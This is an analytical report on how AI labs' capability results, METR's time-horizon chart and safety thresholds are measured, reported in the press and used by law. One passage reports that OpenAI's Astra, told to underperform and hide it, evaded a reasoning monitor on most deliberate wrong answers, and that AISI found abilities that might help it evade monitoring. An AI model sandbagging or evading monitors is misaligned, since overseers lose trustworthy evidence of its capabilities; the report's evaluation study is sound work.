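### Where the answers still conflict

Stated this way, the results mostly agree. The agents in the shadow evaluations did all the engineering but showed poor research judgement. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write.

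Some of the apparent conflict comes from the term "open-ended". Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one of these tasks, an upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. The engineer did not know the cause in advance, but anyone could tell when the crashes had stopped. By contrast, the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as an answer.

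In another experiment, which is harder to classify, Anthropic asked a group of agents to find better ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

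Anthropic calls this the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from beginning to end. Kirgis and colleagues classify it as an automatically verifiable task, because the agents were trying to raise their score on a fixed measure. Both descriptions are partly right, because the agents designed every experiment but people chose the problem and how to score it. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the 97% is a poor guide to its practical value.

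People disagree about whether models' research judgement is improving. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestions better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. If the two results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the improvement is about 1 to 25 percentage points.

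Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers took a detour at one decision in ten and chose well at the rest, a model with these success rates would do better at about 24% of decisions. Anthropic calls the improvement an early signal, which is fair. The shadow evaluations have not yet followed judgement over time, so they cannot show whether it is improving.

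People also disagree about how much this judgement matters. Anthropic argues that AI progress mostly comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models are already good at this. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents may speed up narrow, measurable tasks, but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress. Both sides appeal to Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

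1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If k is 100, the whole process becomes 17 times as fast when s is 95%, but only twice as fast when s is 50%. Anthropic's argument assumes that setting the direction takes less than 10% of the work, which would put s above 90%. None of the four results measures s for AI research as a whole. A shortage of computing power could also slow progress, even if s were high.

Anthropic's most direct evidence of an overall effect is a March poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

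### From footnote to headline

The warning about the 52-fold speed-up was in the seventh footnote and was not widely repeated. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview accelerates AI development with 52x code speedup*, a short news summary, reports that the model achieved "a 52x speedup in training AI models", which, if true, would cut a year-long training run to a week.

Another figure varied between news reports because Anthropic had published two versions of it. Anthropic measured Claude's share of the code merged into its main codebase in May at more than 80%. Its leaders had estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the lower figure in its headline, while The Decoder used the higher one. Neither figure measures the share of engineering work that Claude does, since people still direct it and review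 the results. Anthropic also warns that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

According to The State of AI, a viral post about the same report described it as a story about how fast Anthropic was adopting AI. The post did not mention Claude's weakness at choosing goals or Anthropic's argument that the world should have a workable way to pause AI development.

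The claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the work changed more as it spread. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, replaced "leads" with "drives" in its headline. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* describes Claude as "directing" more than a quarter of the research. The headline of ABC Color's *Claude ya hace por sí solo una cuarta parte del trabajo* (2026) says Claude does that share "por sí solo" (by itself), although the article explains that Claude works under human supervision. ABC News used a more cautious headline, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026).

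Journalists are only partly responsible for this drift. In ordinary English, the person who leads a project decides where it is going, so readers who saw only Anthropic's word "leads" could reasonably have understood it as "directing". At AL4, however, a human gives the instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the task, so "does most of the task" would have been a clearer label. A Reuters report in the Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, avoided the problem by adding that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work.

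Coverage of OpenAI's research intern both overstated and understated the company's claim. Help Net Security's headline, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, presents the company's own assessment as fact. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* describes the work as "menial tasks", which is hard to reconcile with tasks that take a skilled researcher several days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* attributes the claim to OpenAI and includes the full definition. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) stresses that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

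A qualifier can also disappear before a journalist sees the result, as when OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses. Sometimes a claim appears in the advertising but not in the technical document. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card, where readers would expect the evidence.

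Anthropic's report also simplified METR's time horizon result. It describes the time horizon as the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete", and only a footnote explains that METR's main measure uses a 50% success rate. It also says METR found that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, which confuses the length of the tasks with how long the model itself works.

### METR's chart as a public symbol

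METR's chart has been popular since it appeared in March 2025. Marcus noted early on that people were using it to predict that AI would do a reasonable job on most messy, hour-long intellectual tasks within a year. By April 2026, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, the chart had become a "Rorschach test" in which people saw different things. Optimists took it as proof that general intelligence was close, people worried about safety took it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives changed their strategies because AI might replace whole departments. Ben's Bites' *A look at the AI nonprofit METR* reports that Wall Street investors use the chart too.

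METR did not design its chart to predict job losses or an AI takeover, so the chart alone does not support either conclusion. Thompson (2026) argues in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that a measure loses precision as it becomes a popular meme.

*AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a news item from the British radio station Coast FM, illustrates this loss of precision. It reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The time horizon is what doubles. With the slope calculated earlier for Opus 4.5, doubling it would raise a model's success rate on a given task from 50% to about 60%, a useful improvement that few people would call twice as good.

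METR has tried to correct such misreadings by speaking to journalists and, in its February progress report, recommending an MIT Technology Review article on common misunderstandings of the chart. In January, METR (2026) published a list of limitations by one of the chart's main authors. According to the list, time horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time.

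Witkin argues that METR could have made a different chart from the same study. METR had scored its tasks for messiness, and on the messier half, which was closer to real work, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result, and that a chart of it would never have had the same impact. He also criticises METR for announcing that it had measured the "length of tasks AI agents can complete" when it had tested contrived software tasks.

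Defenders of the chart care more about its trend than about any single point. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the trend, because it matters little whether the latest horizon is 12 hours or 16. One reader who replied to Witkin objected to the conclusion that nobody could save the graph, arguing that it clearly contains some information and that critics should predict where its trend will and won't hold. Another agreed with much of the criticism but thought the exact values hardly matter if the growth is exponential.

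Witkin replies that errors in the human times could distort the slope too. On issues from METR's own codebase, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the people it had timed, and familiarity with the work may help more on long tasks than on short ones. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose specialists would be ten times as fast on the longest tasks and no faster on the shortest, with the advantage growing steadily in between. The tasks in the original suite span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. That range would shrink to a factor of 1,000, or 10 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become just over nine. The growth would be slower but still exponential, so Witkin's objection is much stronger against the individual horizons than against the trend.

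The trend is less reliable for predicting the distant future. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate its own development, has called METR's work the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable systems. But METR notes in its list that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to how much the growth will accelerate, and there is little data on this. Changing that one assumption can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

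### What readers take from the numbers

Headlines show what outlets published, but not what readers believed. Someone who reads that Claude "drives" a quarter of Anthropic's research may picture a laboratory without people, or may dismiss the claim as advertising. None of the reports or news stories above tested what readers believed. METR's author saw many misinterpretations, but people who misread a chart in public may not be typical of everyone who saw it.

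An experiment could separate the effect of a result from the effect of its presentation. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a passage about the 52-fold speed-up, the same passage with its footnote, or a passage about only the crash that Claude traced in two hours. They would then ask each person how much of AI research Claude can do. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the footnote changes people's answers, and comparing the first and third would show whether a vivid example influences them more than a number does. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether any difference lasts.

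### Who gains from which result

AI companies benefit from impressive results, which attract customers, investors and staff. Willison suggested that recursive self-improvement had become OpenAI's "new AGI", a grand goal the company could use to frame its progress. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the abilities of Mythos Preview. The company's motive to exaggerate was a good reason to check its claims, but it did not show whether they were true. Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that the model was probably ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, while the evidence on finding them was less clear.

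Anthropic also used its figures to argue for a way to pause development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the same time as the company published its own figures. These warnings may be sincere, but they also make the product sound extremely powerful to customers, so readers can't assume that a company had nothing to gain from an alarming claim.

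Alarming results bring attention to safety advocates' cause and strengthen the case for regulation, so advocates have little incentive to explain that METR's time horizon is for a 50% success rate on software tasks. Sceptics benefit from striking failures. Two rejected papers make a memorable story for people who have long doubted that AI will soon improve itself, and the researchers who ran the shadow evaluations disclosed that they are known for a position in that debate.

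Publishing on a fixed schedule would make it harder for any of these groups to report only the results that suit them. Anthropic plans to update its index regularly and has asked other developers to publish similar figures. OpenAI thinks companies should have to track their progress publicly. These figures would still depend on how each company classifies its own work. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could take a random sample of the tasks behind the 26%, rate them without seeing Anthropic's ratings, and publish how often their ratings match Anthropic's.

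## What evidence company safety thresholds and laws rely on

AI companies use evidence of capability to decide whether to release a model and how to protect it. Several have committed to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a capability threshold, meaning that it can do a specified dangerous thing, such as help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic does so in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

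### Ruling a capability in or out

A company can apply safeguards for a dangerous capability once it has shown that a model has it, or earlier, once its tests can no longer rule it out. To show that a model has the capability, evaluators need to see the model do the dangerous task or something very close to it, and one genuine success may be enough. To rule the capability out, they need to make a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance and still see it fail a test that any model with the capability would pass.

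Few tests can both rule out a dangerous capability and confirm one. For example, anyone who can make a biological weapon can probably spot mistakes in a laboratory protocol, so a model that can't spot them is unlikely to be much help in making one. But even if a model spots them all, it might still be useless at other steps.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. They use a test that 95% of models with the capability would pass, but only 10% of models without it. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it has the capability as

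(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.9),

or about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises to 80%. Now suppose that models have improved so much that 90% of those without the capability pass too. A pass then raises the chance only from 30% to 31%. The evaluators can no longer rule the capability out, but they have learned almost nothing about whether the model has it.

Whether to act at that point depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the losses safeguards cause. If safeguards cause a loss of C and would prevent a harm of size H, a company that compares only expected losses should use them once the chance of that harm exceeds C/H. If H is a hundred times C, any chance above 1% is enough. Acting before the danger is certain therefore makes sense for catastrophic risks, even though safeguards also block some legitimate research.

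According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons, and released it in 2025 with the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

### How OpenAI came to call Astra "Critical"

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

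OpenAI's post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) concludes that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It cites expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days but gives no scores. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI published little evidence for the pause, but the pause is easy to reverse.

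On 1 September, OpenAI made the stronger claim that Astra was Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had known about.

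OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates the problem with the original benchmark. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but broke in through a different published flaw that it recalled. This success shows that the model can attack this program using recalled information, but it is poor evidence that the model can work out how to exploit an unfamiliar flaw.

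The most direct evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and then supervised it only for safety and to check the results. In 29 hours, the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

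Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These findings may be compatible. Irregular might use a stricter definition of "hardened", and it tested the model without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts allowed web access and up to 64 subagents. But the criterion requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI describes only two such successes in its own expert-led tests, without naming the products. The evidence shows that Astra can attack some well-protected systems. It is reasonable to infer that it could do the same to many others, and a company that waited to demonstrate this on a long list of products would be applying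 its safeguards late.

### Biological tests with movable results

OpenAI also treats Astra as High, the level below Critical, in biology. The High threshold concerns helping novices create known threats. OpenAI used four written tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a cut-off based on how experts perform. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated its scores with every refusal counted as correct.

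| Test | Cut-off | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds three of the four cut-offs if refusals count as correct, but only two if they count as wrong. Counting them as correct is the cautious choice, since a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. OpenAI suspects that the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols are close to saturation, and may retire both. It therefore describes the High rating as a precaution that further laboratory studies could overturn. The trial with novices described earlier supports this caveat, because high scores on written tests did not lead to much practical help.

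Anthropic uses the same virology test but treats a score as notable at a lower cut-off, the experts' average of 22.1%. OpenAI's cut-off of 31% is roughly what the best fifth of experts achieve. Current models score far above both, so the difference no longer affects the outcome, but an earlier model scoring 25% would have reached Anthropic's cut-off and not OpenAI's.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI had to rule out that Astra could help an expert create a dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without people. Astra fell short on all four tests OpenAI now uses for this. In one, it had to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. It scored 0.40, below OpenAI's cut-off of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI reasons that predicting these effects is easier than designing something new, so a low score suggests that the model can't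 do the harder task either.

This is the right kind of argument for ruling a capability out, but it depends on the choice of tests and cut-offs. For the protein test and two other new ones, OpenAI based the cut-offs, which it calls preliminary, partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. All four tests measure how well a model makes predictions from biological data. A model might do badly at that but still help an expert in other ways, such as by suggesting ideas.

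The argument also holds only if Astra was trying to do well. When OpenAI instructed the model to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect Astra hiding its abilities. The fact that the monitor raised no warning therefore adds little to the case for ruling out Critical, although this does not show that Astra hid its abilities in the biology tests. The evidence from the successful attacks on the browser and the operating system is unaffected.

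### Anthropic's thresholds when the tests run out

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the model saturates many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations. The company therefore relied more on trends in performance, which it calls noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from its staff, which it calls subjective and not necessarily reliable. It also now puts less emphasis on whether any single test rules a capability in or out, and instead publishes an overall assessment of risk.

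Anthropic considers it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview meets the CB-1 threshold. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 cut-off for a notable result. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 and 0.91, so a difference of only 0.02 separates a pass from a fail on the first task. Anthropic applied strong safeguards without settling the question.

The evidence on CB-2 came mainly from over a dozen experts, who tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic had decided that a 4 from at least a third of the experts would suggest CB-2 capability. If 13 independent experts took part, the absence of any 4s is good evidence that fewer than about 21% of such experts would give one, which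 is below the one-third cut-off. But the ratings are not fully independent, because the experts all tested the same model and may share blind spots.

Anthropic also ran two small trials with biologists who had doctoral-level training but no background in weapons. In one, each participant wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked it for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 such errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. In the other trial, 10 people using Mythos Preview planned a catastrophic scenario, and graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

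The protocol trial also shows how uncertain results from such small groups are. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged fewer errors (5.6) than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. But the earlier group had four days to complete the task instead of three, so this does not show that Opus 4.5 was better.

Human evidence of this kind can reveal more than a saturated test, such as why a plan would fail. The experts noticed, for example, that the model preferred complicated approaches and rarely challenged a bad idea. But this evidence is slow to gather and hard for others to repeat, and the company's own staff often supply or interpret it. People can also be very wrong about how much AI helps them, as METR's trial with programmers showed.

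Staff judgement mattered even more for Anthropic's threshold on automated research, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress into one. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend. Anthropic attributed the extra progress to causes other than AI doing research and concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold. Outsiders can see that progress sped up, but they would need the company's internal records to judge why.

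Neither threshold determined how Anthropic released Mythos Preview. According to a footnote in the system card, the policy did not require the company to withhold the model from the public. Anthropic limited access because of the model's verified attacks on real software, described earlier.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the wording of CB-2

Anthropic decided in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 should have CB-1 protections but did not reach the company's higher thresholds for weapons or automated research. It then relied on this judgement to assess two other models (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 could not have reached those thresholds either. The company reasoned similarly about Claude Haiku 5.5, whose weapons-related abilities it tested only with automated evaluations, without experts or human participants.

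Comparing models in this way saves a lot of expert time, but if Anthropic is wrong about Opus 5.5, it may also be wrong about the models it compares with Opus 5.5. The method assumes that a model weaker overall is also weaker at the dangerous task. Haiku 5.5 is far from Anthropic's best model, but it beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. This did not change Anthropic's conclusion, because Haiku 5.5 struggled to design new sequences.

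Anthropic's safeguards suggest that the line between CB-1 and CB-2 is less sharp than the labels imply. Anthropic places both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 between these two thresholds, but it gave Opus 5.5 broader protections, including limits on some biology research that could be used for harm.

The definition of CB-2 has changed too. The original version covered significant help to threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic conceded in the Mythos Preview system card that many models already met this definition if it was read very literally, because they made such teams more productive. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a later version, which Anthropic calls a clarification, requires a model to be able to functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

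The change matches what Anthropic had said it meant, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach. In June 2026, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but still placed it below CB-2. That placement would have been much harder to defend under the older wording. Anthropic again found that Mythos 5.1 fell short of replacing rare experts, "with some uncertainty". Any comparison of these verdicts over time has to account for the definition as well as the test results.

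thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had argued at that model's release that Anthropic's process was breaking down and would not reliably get the right answer for Opus 5. The post nevertheless supported the release of Opus 4.6. A weak process can still reach the right decision when a model is well below the threshold, but it has less room for error as models approach it.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is the most specific of the main rules on testing. It calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art. Companies choose the methods, and the code's examples include benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and uplift studies. Results should reflect the model's ability rather than a flaw in the set-up, hold outside the test, and be reproducible. Evaluators should try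 as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company has searched early enough and found nobody qualified.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, largely lets developers decide how to assess their models and how good the evidence must be. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they define and assess capability thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far third parties were involved. They must follow their own framework, but can change it if they publish the new version and their reasons. A company could therefore reword a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2, and still comply. New York's RAISE Act, which takes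 effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly, but judging whether they were the right tests is harder without an agreed standard. The same problem applies to the voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which is a method of testing a model.

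If a law required a particular benchmark, compliance would be easier to check, but the benchmark might be saturated or contaminated before the law took effect. The EU avoids this by setting quality standards instead, although regulators then need enough expertise to recognise a poor evaluation.

### Advice for the people who read the results

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, condenses the approach of Salaudeen and colleagues, described earlier, into three questions: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It is mainly meant to help readers recognise exaggerated claims.

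The same questions are useful when a company claims that a model is not dangerous. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could not provide the help that CB-2 describes. One of its tests gave ten biologists up to 16 hours each to produce a complete plan. That task matches the claim, but a hostile group could spend months on a plan and might include people with weapons experience. The result supports a narrower claim about what biologists without that experience can do in two working days.

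The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes the underlying problem as an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Stanford's questions help a reader find a mismatch between a test and a claim, but they can't close the gap when nobody has run a more realistic test. A policymaker then has to choose between waiting for better evidence and requiring precautions without it.

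### Who should do the testing

Developers have the best access to their models. They can test a version that never refuses, examine the full logs and use as much computing time as they like. They also decide which tests to run and when to stop, and a finding that a model is dangerous can delay its release.

Specialist companies and nonprofits bring expertise and some independence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before its release, including a version trained not to refuse. But the developer usually chooses these evaluators and decides how long they can test the model. Astra's system card contains OpenAI's account of Irregular's and SecureBio's findings, which is less independent than a report the evaluators publish themselves.

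Public institutes depend on developers for access, though not for income. According to OpenAI, AISI had limited time to study whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning, and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. In long cybersecurity simulations, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. AISI found that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring, but because of these limits, AISI drew no conclusion about whether the model would succeed.

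Governments can still gain a lot from having their own testers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as hacking and weapons. AISI published its own results on hacking, so the British government did not have to rely only on the company's description of a model that most people could not use. Public institutes can also help write tests that developers run. AISI and its American counterpart worked with the security company Gray Swan on a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and Anthropic now reports results on it for its own and competitors' models.

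The embedded evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in could examine the evidence that is hardest to check from outside. They could interview staff whose reports influenced a decision, or ask new experts to grade the virus protocols without telling them which ones people had written with the model's help. Their independence would depend on who pays them, whether they can choose what to examine, and whether the company can stop them from publishing.
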